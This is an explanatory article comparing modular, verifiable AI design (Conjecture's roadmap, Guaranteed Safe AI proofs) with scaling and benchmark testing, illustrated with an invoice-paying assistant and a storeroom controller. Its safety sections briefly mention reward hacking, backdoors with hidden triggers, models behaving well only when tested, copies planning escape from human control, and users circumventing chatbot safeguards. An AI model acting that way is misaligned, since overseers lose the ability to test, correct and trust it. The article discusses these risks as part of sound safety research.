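# Modular, verifiable construction of AI compared with scaling and benchmark evaluation

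## The two ways of building AI, and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that once needed human judgement, such as translating a letter or deciding whether a bill is correct. Engineers build it in two ways. In modular construction, they assemble a system from separate parts, each with a stated job that someone can check on its own. In scaling, they train one large model, improve it by adding parameters, training data and computation, and judge progress by its scores on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks. The chatbots and coding assistants of 2026 get most of their ability from scaling. Critics of scaling object that nobody can predict with much confidence what such a system will do in an untested case. A newer proposal draws on both approaches by having a large trained model write ordinary software and a computer check a proof that the software does what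 it should.

### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Numbers pass through layers of simple units, and every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change. The largest language models have billions, possibly trillions, of parameters, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis on what benchmark scores measure.

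A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word. To train it, developers run it on text whose next word they know. A formula called the loss turns the model's output into a single number, which is high when the model gave the true word a low probability. An algorithm then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The process repeats with new batches of text, through billions of examples.

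Developers call this stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

People write the training code and choose the network's layout, data and loss, but they don't program the abilities it develops. In a network trained on images, early layers may come to detect edges, and deeper layers may combine edges into shapes and faces, without a programmer asking for an edge detector. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts such systems with ordinary programs. He writes that a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person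 programmed it to, whereas nobody can say precisely why a model summarising a financial document picks one word over another. He quotes a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

Since the abilities come from data, they tend to be weakest where there was little of it. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance tends to decline in languages that are less common in the training data. A model trained mostly on English bills could work well for years and then make mistakes when a new supplier sends bills in Thai.

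### How engineers build and check ordinary software

Programmers divide ordinary software into modules, pieces of code that each do one job. For example, a small module might decide whether a company may pay an invoice. Suppose the company has approved an order for *o*, has already paid *p* against it, and receives a new invoice for *a*. If *p* + *a* is no more than *o*, the module pays *a*. Otherwise it holds the invoice for a person to review.

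A specification is a precise statement of what a part or a system must or must not do. Here, it could state that the total paid against an order must never exceed the approved amount. A contract is a specification that states what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. This module assumes that o is zero or more and that p is the sum paid so far. If another part of the system supplies a wrong p, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the module has no fault.

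Engineers can check the module in several ways. A unit test runs it alone on chosen inputs. For example, with an approved order of €1,000 and nothing paid yet, an invoice for €1,000 should go through and one for €1,001 should not. Integration tests run partly assembled components, and a system test runs the assembled whole from end to end, as Google's *Testing for Reliability* explains. According to the same text, passing tests doesn't necessarily prove that a system is reliable, but failing them generally proves that it isn't. Unit tests are also "limited by the imagination of the engineer writing them", as Graves, a Google engineer, writes in *Larger Testing*. They tend to replace the module's neighbours with simple stand-ins, and if the engineer has misunderstood how a neighbour behaves, the stand-in will repeat the mistake and the test will pass.

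A proof, by contrast, covers every input at once. Before the first payment, p is zero, which is no more than o. The module makes a payment only if the new total would be at most o, so p is still within the limit after each payment. Therefore, no sequence of invoices can push p past o. In formal verification, a computer checks this kind of argument against a program or a mathematical model of it.

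The wording of the specification matters a great deal. If it had required only that no single payment exceed the approved amount, a module could have paid the same €900 invoice twice against a €1,000 order and still satisfied it.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Benchmarks grew out of a machine learning practice that Kearns describes, in which developers split their data in two, train on one part and report accuracy on the other. The split guards against contamination, where test answers leak into the training data and the model can repeat them from memory.

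In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argue that a benchmark is not equivalent to a large batch of unit tests. Engineers can run one small part of a program in isolation, they write, but can't do this with a network whose internals they don't understand. They add that fixing a model's performance on one evaluation often unexpectedly breaks it on others. Conjecture had a stake in the argument because it was promoting its own tools for building AI out of legible pieces. Still, the difference is real, because engineers can trace a failed unit test to a particular module but can trace a lower benchmark score only to the model as a whole.

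The scoring rule can determine whether a model looks about half-ready for a job or nowhere near ready. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 160 bookkeeping tasks, including entering vendor bills and invoices. Accountants had written a checklist for each task, with about 14 items on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the items. Benchek and colleagues also ran every task eight times and counted how often a model got everything right in all eight runs. No model did so on more than 2.6% of tasks.

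### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose now that a company wants an assistant that reads incoming invoices and pays them.

The company could build the assistant as one end-to-end model, a single trained network that maps inputs to outputs without separately designed steps. The model would take a scanned invoice and the company's order records and produce a payment instruction. To test it, the company compares the model's payments on 1,000 past invoices not used in training with those its clerks made. If the model gets 970 right, the company has a fair estimate of how the assistant will do on similar invoices. It can look at the 30 mistakes, but it can't trace any of them to a faulty line of code. It also has no upper limit on what a mistake could cost, since nothing in the design stops the model from paying €90,000 on a €900 bill.

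Alternatively, the company could build three parts:

- a reader, which turns the scan into fields such as supplier, order number, amount and bank account;
- a matcher, which finds the purchase order that the invoice belongs to;
- a payment rule in ordinary code, the module described above, which never pays more than the approved order.

Finance departments already work roughly this way without AI. The University of Texas at El Paso requires a three-way match, in which the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice must agree. If they don't, payment stops until someone resolves the discrepancy, according to the university's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Even this simple rule has an exception that whoever writes the specification has to know. For contracted services with a fixed monthly charge, one receipt at the start of the fiscal year is enough.

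The three-part assistant has a firm ceiling on each order, but the ceiling doesn't make the reader accurate. Invoices come in too many layouts to write rules for them all, so the reader will almost certainly be a trained network too. If it misreads €1,250 as €1,520 and the order was for €2,000, the payment rule lets the wrong amount through. A misread bank account is worse, because the company can then pay the correct sum to a stranger even though every proved property still holds. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on invoices and receipts and found international bank account numbers much harder than other fields, with zeros misread as the letter O or U. These numbers contain check digits that ordinary code can use to catch most such errors, but only if someone thinks to add the check.

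Splitting a job into parts can also lose information when one part passes its output to the next. Berghaus and colleagues compared giving a model the image of a document with giving it only the text that a separate program had extracted from the image. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, a bank's research team (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on much longer documents and got the opposite result. They used 120 customer files from the Singapore bank OCBC, totaling about 3,000 scanned pages.

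| Documents | Study | Best accuracy, one model reading directly | Best accuracy, separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned receipts | Berghaus and colleagues | 87.46% | 47.00% |
| Scanned invoices | Berghaus and colleagues | 92.71% | 64.03% |
| Clean synthetic invoices | Berghaus and colleagues | 96.50% | 85.45% |
| Long scanned financial files | Han and colleagues | 55.91% | 87.27% |

The results probably differ because the teams divided the task at different points. Berghaus and colleagues used a converter that discarded the page's visual appearance and passed its errors on to the model. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) also describes this weakness in text-first pipelines. On the clean invoices, nearly every model, large or small, scored 84 or 85% when it depended on the converter. The bank's pipeline cleaned up the scans, used the extracted text to select the few relevant pages,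 and then had a model examine both the text and the layout of those pages. Its models were also small and probably struggled with eighty-page reports. So neither result settles whether one model or a series of steps reads documents more accurately in general.

The bank's team removed the steps one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell, which is hard to do with a single network. Removing page selection lowered accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, depending on the models in use, and removing image clean-up lowered it by 6 to 16 points.

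All the percentages in the table are per field. At 92.71%, an invoice with seven fields would be entirely correct only about 59% of the time if the errors were independent, which they probably aren't.

### Most real systems mix the two

Few AI products are built purely one way or the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Much of that system is ordinary software.

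Coding agents, which write and run programs for users, show how much the proportions can vary. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven of them. They describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and decides which actions it may take. The smallest harness has about 100 lines, and the largest, OpenAI's Codex, has about 1.1 million. Yet the smallest has reported scores on a standard programming benchmark in the same range as those of far bigger systems, and most of the extra code deals with matters such as safety and the user interface. The comparison is rough because the developers reported their own scores and used different models. Results on the accounting benchmark also suggest that the harness has little effect on scores. When Benchek and colleagues replaced a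 plain harness with one designed for accounting work, scores rose by 1.2 percentage points on average.

In these systems, most of the skill seems to come from the trained model, while the code around it limits what the model can do. For instance, the accounting harness blocked a tool call if the model had already made an identical one. A company could limit its end-to-end invoice model in the same way by sending every payment through the coded rule. Each order would then have the same ceiling as in the three-part design, but only if the model had no other route to the bank account.

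Wrapping adds its own difficulties because the model's account of what has happened must match the code's. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen openly downloadable models on office and household tasks, including matching invoices to purchase orders. It scored the final state of the records, regardless of how convincing the model's closing message was. In some runs, the software's reply to an action such as a booking or a refund did not make clear whether the action had gone through. When it had failed, the models completed 14 of 180 runs, compared with 70 of 180 on the same tasks with clear replies. An invoice assistant that cannot tell whether a payment went through may leave a supplier unpaid, or pay twice if nothing else tracks payments.

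The two approaches therefore differ only in how much of the work happens inside trained weights and how much in parts that people can specify and check. Their supporters disagree on three questions. The first is what anyone can guarantee about the whole assistant from a proof about its payment rule or a score on 1,000 old invoices. The second is whether a trained network has distinct parts, so that an engineer could find the part that reads the amount and check it separately from the part that reads the bank account. The third is whether next year's model, if it scores 990 where this year's scored 970, is better at reading invoices in general or only at reading those 1,000.

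## The case for building from parts that people understand

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour have made one of the fullest cases for modular AI. Leahy had previously worked on scaling as a co-founder of EleutherAI, a grassroots group that built some of the earliest open-source language models. In 2022 he, Alfour and Sid Black started Conjecture in London. Most of its founders and early staff were EleutherAI alumni, according to its launch announcement. Leahy and Alfour first set out their alternative in a short proposal, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), and then in the December 2024 roadmap for "cognitive software", their term for programs that do work people can explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but can't yet write as ordinary code.

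Safety is the main reason Leahy and Alfour favor this approach. They expect AI on its present course to become able to do everything people do, and they think humanity would be unlikely to survive that.

### Capability without understanding

The argument starts from how engineering normally works. Someone experiments with a small thing, comes to understand it, and uses that understanding to build something larger that works reliably. Understanding also lets the builder predict how the thing will behave outside its normal range, protect it from attackers and teach other people to work on it.

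Leahy and Alfour also argue that in most fields, a lack of understanding limits what builders can do. Early chemists who didn't know what they were mixing often breathed in poison or blew themselves up. Programmers who keep adding features to code they no longer follow eventually find that they can't add or fix anything, which Leahy and Alfour call software senescence. So a capable product is normally a sign that its maker understands it. Anyone who sees an unusually fast and manoeuvrable aeroplane can assume that its designer knows a lot about aeroplanes.

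A developer can make an AI model more capable by training it on more data with more computation, without learning any more about how it works. Leahy and Alfour grant that the process has some nuance. But nobody improves an ordinary program just by adding more lines of code, and something close to that does work for a neural network. Lack of understanding therefore doesn't hold back AI the way it stops a tangled program from growing. A model that nobody understands can keep getting better and spread to more uses.

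The claim about ordinary engineering is too strong as stated. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that ignorance usually slows people down and that their failures teach them something before the stakes get very high. That would be enough to support the conclusion, provided that capability depends much less on understanding in AI than in other fields.

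Developers of large models can predict some of the effects of adding data and computation, because the loss tends to fall along a fairly regular curve, a power law. Conjecture argues that developers cannot tell from these curves which abilities will appear. It points to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose users were still finding new abilities and unexplained failures long after its release.

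Leahy and Alfour also want readable code so that courts can find out who is responsible for harm. Suppose a programmer at Facebook added a line to a handwritten recommendation program that cut the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%. Investigators could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, and they could clear everyone else. If a trained network has the same effect, the company can blame "the algorithm". Outsiders could still measure the effect by comparing how widely different groups' posts spread, but they couldn't use that measurement to identify a decision or the person who made it.

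### The Oracle comparison

Leahy and Alfour illustrate what software is like when nobody understands it with a story that a former Oracle employee posted on the forum Hacker News. Oracle's database has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings, called flags, that interact in undocumented ways. A programmer who changes a single line has to run millions of tests, which takes days on a cluster of computers, and thousands of the tests fail. The programmer then adjusts flags until the failures go away, and the change is added to the code months later.

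Leahy and Alfour think AI developers are worse off than Oracle's programmers, who at least have code to read and small pieces to test alone. Because AI developers lack these, Leahy and Alfour refuse to call benchmark-style evaluations tests. Suppose an invoice assistant mishandles credit notes, which reduce what a company owes. In ordinary code, a programmer can run the part that handles credit notes alone, step through it and find the line that adds where it should subtract. The developer of an end-to-end model can add 50 credit notes to the benchmark and learn that the model gets 31 right, but has no separate credit-note part to run.

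Leahy and Alfour complain that fixing one evaluation often breaks others, but Oracle's database has the same problem, since a one-line change there breaks thousands of tests. They are also sure that, despite its tests, the database contains serious security flaws that nobody will ever find because the code is too complex.

The story comes from a single anonymous account. It also fits poorly with the main argument, because Oracle has kept selling and extending a product that, by this account, nobody understands. Enough testing apparently lets developers extend a system well beyond what they understand, though it takes a lot of time.

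### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture's first proposal was to build AI that works through problems the way people do. Its example was a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of a person's reasoning rather than copy the brain. Each step could run as a neural network or as ordinary code, as long as its outputs and effects matched the human version and nothing unexplained went on underneath.

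Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why. It accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but it wanted designers to use as little as possible and to record where and why they used it. It modeled this approach on Rust, a programming language that blocks unsafe uses of memory by default. A programmer who needs one has to mark that code "unsafe", so a reviewer knows where to look. In the three-part invoice assistant, the invoice reader would carry such a mark and the payment rule would not. The mark would show the company where to add check digits and human reviewers, but it wouldn't improve the reader's accuracy.

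The systems were meant to be human-like because institutions are already set up to deal with people. Audits, laws and job descriptions are all designed for workers with roughly human abilities. An accounts clerk can make mistakes or steal, but can't spend an afternoon studying every payment the company has ever made and find a pattern that its auditors always miss. To test whether a system stays in this range, Conjecture proposed replacing the people in any procedure with the AI and seeing whether the procedure still works in much the same way.

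Conjecture proposed bounded systems, whose abilities and possible effects people can limit in advance. It hoped that careful users could use them to work on the harder problem of making more powerful AI safe. It did not claim that bounded systems would share human values or be safe with a malicious or careless user.

Readers who commented on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* mostly wanted to know how the plan would be carried out. Conjecture had withheld nearly all technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One commenter wrote that the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Others said they couldn't judge the plan without a concrete line of research. Some were kinder, including one who welcomed an approach that was not obviously bad and was very different from everyone else's, because nobody yet knew how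 to make advanced AI safe.

One objection to the chess example is hard to answer. A commenter who is an ordinary club player said that players look only a few moves ahead, and that most of their skill is a feeling for good moves and positions that they can't put into words. The commenter thought AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, played in much the same way, by combining an opaque network with search. If that is right, a system that plays chess well for the same reasons humans do would still be mostly Magic. Conjecture partly concedes this in a footnote that counts much of human intuition as Magic too.

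Alfour had described a related difficulty in December 2022, two months before the proposal appeared, in a conversation with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, about the risks of advanced AI. Conjecture later published the conversation. Alfour argued that people are very bad at breaking complex concepts into smaller, more tractable pieces unless they get a lot of quantitative feedback, and he gave psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He was explaining why it is hard to make AI safe, and neither man was assessing the proposal. But writing down human reasoning step by step requires breaking concepts up in this way, and in one of the fields he named.

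Christiano was more hopeful about feedback. He thought researchers could reproduce many of the dangerous problems on a small scale and measure whether a remedy worked. One such problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by means its designers didn't intend. The amount of feedback available probably varies a lot between jobs. A company that wants to reproduce its clerks' reasoning about invoices has years of their decisions to compare with, while a laboratory that wants to reproduce a scientist's judgement about which problem to work on has much less.

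Human-like reasoning may also be less safe than it sounds once it runs on a computer. One commenter pointed out that people could run many copies at high speed, which would in effect give the copies thousands of years to plan an escape from human control. This commenter thought the danger would be smaller if the copies kept something close to human values. Another reader, replying to a different critic, argued that developers would have powers over such a system that nobody has over a person, since they could edit it, wipe its memory and run it through thousands of test scenarios.

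### The roadmap

By December 2024 the plan had five phases. Leahy and Alfour warned that the order was a simplification, because several phases were under way at once.

| Phase | What Conjecture wanted to build | State in December 2024, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Tactics, an online platform for programs that call language models | Open to the public for trial |
| 2. Language design | CTAC, a programming language with model calls built in | Early proof of concept |
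| 3. Horizontal scaling | Many small, readable programs that stay coherent as their number grows | Some debugging tools in use inside the company |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Models that learn chosen knowledge under close observation | Internal research, "highly speculative" |
| 5. Cognitive Emulation | Programs that reproduce human reasoning | "A fair amount of work", no details |

Phase 1 came about because Conjecture's researchers had found that database connections, logins and server maintenance slowed them down more than a shortage of ideas did. Tactics handled these tasks. With one line of code, a user could ask a language model for a random fluffy mammal, store the answer and make the program available online.

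CTAC was meant to give programmers better control over model calls. It was inspired by Ltac, a language for controlling Coq, a program that helps mathematicians write and check proofs. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and restores the whole proof to its earlier state if the step fails. An invoice program could use a similar command when matching an invoice to an order. If the match failed halfway, the program would discard everything it had recorded during the attempt, so a partial match could not affect a later payment. In most languages, a programmer has to save and restore those records by hand. Leahy and Alfour also imagined a "reflect" command that would have the model examine a record of what the program had just done, and a "reify" command that would turn such a record into a new reusable program.

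Every line of a CTAC program is readable, but the language model that a line calls is as opaque as before. If a program asks the model for a random fluffy mammal, ordinary code can check the answer against a list of mammals, but it can't tell from one answer whether the choice was random, and "fluffy" has no exact definition. A contract for a model call will therefore often cover the form of the answer but only part of its content. Errors also add up over a series of calls. If twenty calls are each right 99% of the time, all twenty will be right only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and no check catches them. The programmer does get a record of each call, which at least makes it possible to find the one that went wrong.

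### Horizontal scaling and the example of Voyager

Leahy and Alfour distinguish horizontal scaling, in which a system takes on more tasks of similar difficulty, from vertical scaling, in which it takes on harder ones. An invoice assistant scales horizontally when it learns to handle credit notes, travel claims and bills in foreign currencies, and vertically when it learns to judge whether a supplier's late delivery entitles the company to withhold payment under a forty-page contract.

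Horizontal scaling is hard because the pieces have to work together, even though each new one is simple. If one programmer's travel-claim module records amounts with tax and another's invoice module records them without, both can pass their own tests and the monthly total will still be wrong. With hundreds of pieces, no one person can remember all such conventions.

Leahy and Alfour's example of a system that grows in this way is Voyager, a research project in which OpenAI's GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft. In response to a series of prompts, GPT-4 writes short JavaScript programs, called skills, that act in the game through a fixed set of commands. Voyager keeps the skills, and later ones can call earlier ones. For example, a skill for making a tool could call an existing skill for mining the ore. Over time the system can do more, while GPT-4 itself stays the same.

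Leahy and Alfour call this a crystalline learning system, because what it learns ends up in separate pieces of code instead of being spread over millions of weights. A person can open a skill, read it, correct it or delete it, or write a new one by hand. They describe three moments at which people can step in:

- before a skill runs, by reviewing its code;
- while it runs, by watching it and pausing it when necessary;
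- afterwards, by studying the record of what it did.

They then looked through some of the skills from one of Voyager's runs. Some were sensible, such as craftChest and mineCoalOre. Others were what they call badly abstracted slop, with names like catchFiveFishSafely, mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe and mineFiveCoalOresV2. A good programmer would write one mining skill and let the caller state the ore, the tool and the quantity. The names suggest that Voyager instead wrote a new program for each combination, and sometimes a second version of the same one. Someone has to review every near-copy, and a mistake corrected in one may remain in the others. The word "safely" in a file name also isn't a specification, because it doesn't state what the skill must avoid.

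Their remedy is to apply good software engineering practices to what the model writes. They mention stricter type systems, which catch certain mistakes before a program runs, and complexity measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A company could reject any skill whose complexity exceeds a set limit. They regard this as the main problem to solve in phase 3, and they don't report having solved it.

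They inspected only a few skills and measured nothing, so the example can't show how often the bad kind occurs or whether it made Voyager play worse. It does show that a system can gain abilities in a form that people can read. But GPT-4 provided the ability to write the skills and much of the judgement about which one to use in a given situation. The comparison of coding agents by Barbaste and colleagues also suggested that most of the ability in such systems comes from the model.

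Making code readable also doesn't limit what it can do. Leahy and Alfour consider a version of Voyager that controls the mouse and keyboard of an ordinary computer, and they admit that by default nothing would limit what it might learn or do. A ten-line program can be easy to read and still empty a bank account. Reviewers would have to catch such a program, or the system would need a firm rule about which commands a skill may use.

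One commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* argued more generally that a system isn't automatically interpretable, robust or easy to redirect just because it has many parts, so its designers have to demonstrate each of these properties for their particular design. Christiano and Alfour had come close to the same view in their 2022 conversation. According to Conjecture's summary, they agreed in principle that a model with even a simple workspace, such as pencil and paper, can do qualitatively different kinds of thinking from those inside the model alone. Such a system could in theory try to disempower people even if the model had no internal representation of that aim.

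This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a system safe by understanding its parts one at a time. It is a bigger problem for a large opaque model with free internet access. Alfour expected such models to keep notes that tools for inspecting their weights would miss. In a Voyager-like design, much of the workspace is a library of programs that people can at least read.

### Vertical scaling and deliberate teaching

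Some abilities don't fit into small programs, so the model itself has to learn them. Leahy and Alfour's examples are a task that has to be quick, a writing style that would be painful to express as rules, and facts that a model needs while it does other things. The usual method is to train the model on a pile of data and hope that better evaluation scores mean better work. Leahy and Alfour reject this method because it adds abilities that nobody has examined.

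They propose deliberate teaching instead. A developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether the model had learned it, find out how it had combined with the model's existing knowledge, and undo the change if the result was unwelcome. For example, if a supplier changes banks, the company would teach its invoice assistant the new account number and check that it pays that supplier correctly. It would also need to check that the assistant hasn't learned a broader lesson that a fraudster could exploit, such as to accept a new account number for any supplier whenever a letter gives one.

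An existing language model is poorly suited to this purpose because it already contains more than anyone can list, and Leahy and Alfour think reverse engineering it looks hopeless. They therefore imagine an "empty language model", which would first learn only patterns, with no facts. Developers would then add the facts an application needs one by one and check what the model generalised from each. They would know which data went in, and they would also know what the model inferred from the data, which Leahy and Alfour call cognitive provenance. Leahy and Alfour hope this knowledge would make unit tests of a model's abilities possible, and even formal guarantees.

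Patterns and facts probably don't separate so cleanly. For example, it is a fact about the calendar that Thursday follows Wednesday, and it is also a pattern in how people write. A model that had learned no facts might not understand enough language for anyone to teach it. Other researchers have run experiments on whether developers can add, remove or test one ability in a network without disturbing the others.

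Leahy and Alfour call empty language models speculative and write that a true one was too expensive for Conjecture to develop, so the company worked on fine-tuning (further training) existing models instead. It aimed to teach a model a set of facts or instructions and predict how it would generalise from them. They didn't expect this to reach products soon. They write that they had made significant progress and thought they knew how to reach their goal, but they give no experiments or figures to support this.

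Phase 5 returns to Cognitive Emulation. Its suggested milestone is a program that can reuse a large number of the tricks mathematicians use to find proofs, many of which spread by word of mouth. Such a program would have captured some real human expertise. The plan came nearly two years after the first proposal, but it again postpones explaining how to write such a program.

### Bounded systems in a race

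Conjecture conceded from the start that composing simpler systems is a slower route to human-level AI, and cited chess as an example. IBM's Deep Blue needed a great deal of custom human work, yet it was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some sense the simpler program. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, bases a general argument for scaling on the history of such cases.

One commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* recalled that researchers had tried to build intelligence from understood components before deep learning, and that it hadn't worked until they switched to "Magic", Conjecture's term for black-box computation. Another would have liked the project much better if it had begun seven years earlier. A third replied that a rival human genome project, using a different technology, started about seven years late and finished at about the same time as the original.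 But that rival had a faster method, and Conjecture was offering a slower one.

Alfour himself expected developers who were careful about the insides of their models to start behind those who weren't. In the conversation that Conjecture published, Christiano guessed that concern about risk would delay AI by one to two years in his median bad scenario, and he thought longer delays unlikely for institutional and political reasons. If he was right, a careful method that needed five more years would arrive too late to be first.

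How much this matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants to pay invoices doesn't need the most capable AI, and it may well prefer a weaker system that its auditors can follow. The safety programme was more demanding, because its bounded systems had to do difficult research before somebody else built an unbounded one. Leahy and Alfour's roadmap deals with this time pressure by assuming that society chooses not to go straight for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They leave the policies for that to a separate plan, *A Narrow Path*.

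### What became of the programme

Conjecture does not appear to have published any results from Tactics or CTAC after the roadmap, or any test of the three later phases. In March 2026 Leahy, its chief executive, announced that the Conjecture project was drawing to a close. The closure is weak evidence about the design, since start-ups close for many reasons and nobody seems to have compared a system built this way with an end-to-end model on the same work. Without such a comparison, the programme has also left little evidence that its method can produce the abilities that scaling has.

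Leahy moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and is now its US executive director. ControlAI's profile of him, *Connor Leahy*, describes him as now focused on policy. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025 on the case for a worldwide ban. Such a ban would bring about the choice that the roadmap had assumed.

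## The case for proving safety against a specification and a world model

Leahy and Alfour wanted people to understand the parts of an AI system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) would let the AI itself stay opaque, as long as a computer can check a proof that what it does is safe. They set out and named this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group of seventeen includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and the physicist Max Tegmark.

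Their framework has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The payment rule in the invoice assistant needed no world model, because its specification covered only the numbers going into and out of a piece of code. To guarantee that no fraudster ever receives its money, the company would need a world model that describes how fraudsters forge letters, how clerks respond to them and how banks handle disputed transfers.

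### The form of the guarantee

David Dalrymple, the first of the seventeen, also planned a research programme for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the guarantee in roughly this form:

For every C in I: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here I is the family of starting conditions the system might plausibly meet, C is any one of them, and p is a limit people set in advance. The bound has to hold under the worst condition in the family, even if nobody thought of trying it, whereas a test result is an average over the conditions somebody tried.

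The probability comes from the world model, which can leave the likelihood of some events unspecified. For example, if people walk in and out of a room unpredictably, the model can list everything they might do without assigning a probability to each action. The bound then has to hold whatever they do.

Dalrymple's sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that never acts passes automatically, even if it lets a blackout spread, so developers also have to specify what the controller must accomplish.

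### A worked example

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a storeroom for medicines. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above or below its target. Each minute the AI can warm or cool the room by an amount u, which is never more than half a degree. An engineer finds that a tenth of any deviation disappears by itself each minute, so the deviation one minute later, x′, is

x′ = 0.9x + u, with |u| ≤ 0.5

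This equation is the world model. The specification requires the room to stay within 5 degrees of the target. If |x| ≤ 5 now, then 0.9x lies between −4.5 and 4.5, and u can shift it by at most 0.5, so |x′| ≤ 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so a room that starts within 5 degrees of the target always stays within 5 degrees.

The certificate is just the number 5 and a line of arithmetic. In a system with thousands of variables, an equivalent certificate could be very hard to find, but it would usually be much easier to check. The proof also doesn't depend on how the AI chooses u, so it holds even if the AI is badly trained or is trying to ruin the medicines, as long as it can't exceed half a degree per minute.

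Suppose builders insulate the walls and the true coefficient becomes 0.95. Starting from 5 degrees, full heating raises the deviation to 4.75 + 0.5 = 5.25 in one minute, to about 7 in ten minutes, and eventually to almost 10. The proof's arithmetic is still correct, and a proof checker would still accept it, but the proof describes the room as it was before the insulation.

The engineer could have prepared for the insulation with a looser world model that allows any coefficient from 0 to 0.95. The proof then works only if the AI's limit drops to 0.25 degrees, since 0.95 × 5 + 0.25 = 5. This guarantee covers the room before and after it is insulated, but the AI loses half its heating and cooling power.

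Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The storeroom controller takes 1,440 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a whole day is 99.86%. If ε is one in a thousand, it falls to about 24%. The real room would probably stay safe much more often than that, because most errors in the model wouldn't push the temperature out of range. But ε has to come from measurement and judgement, because no proof can supply it.

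### Why testing isn't enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give high assurance that an AI system is safe. They write that OpenAI spent months evaluating the model behind ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor that makes a system behave badly in response to a hidden trigger and is cryptographically hard to find without knowing that trigger.

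They accept that enough testing can support an estimate of how often a system fails. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, they conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. This is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. They worry more that conditions will change. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

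Two further problems grow with the AI's abilities. A capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof deals well with this, since the storeroom bound holds whatever the AI intends. Powerful AI will also change the world it works in, so developers should expect distribution shift. A proof helps less here, because a world model can go out of date just as a test set can.

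Proponents cite bridges as evidence that theory helps. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for calculating from a model but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers rely mostly on estimates and generous safety margins.

### Levels of assurance

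Dalrymple and colleagues treat safety as a matter of degree. They rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
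| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that automatically searches for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Ordinary tests are at levels 1 to 3 of the verifier scale. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the developer at least knows how much of the possible range the checks have yet to cover. At level 9, the chance of failure under the world model is certain to be no higher than the stated one.

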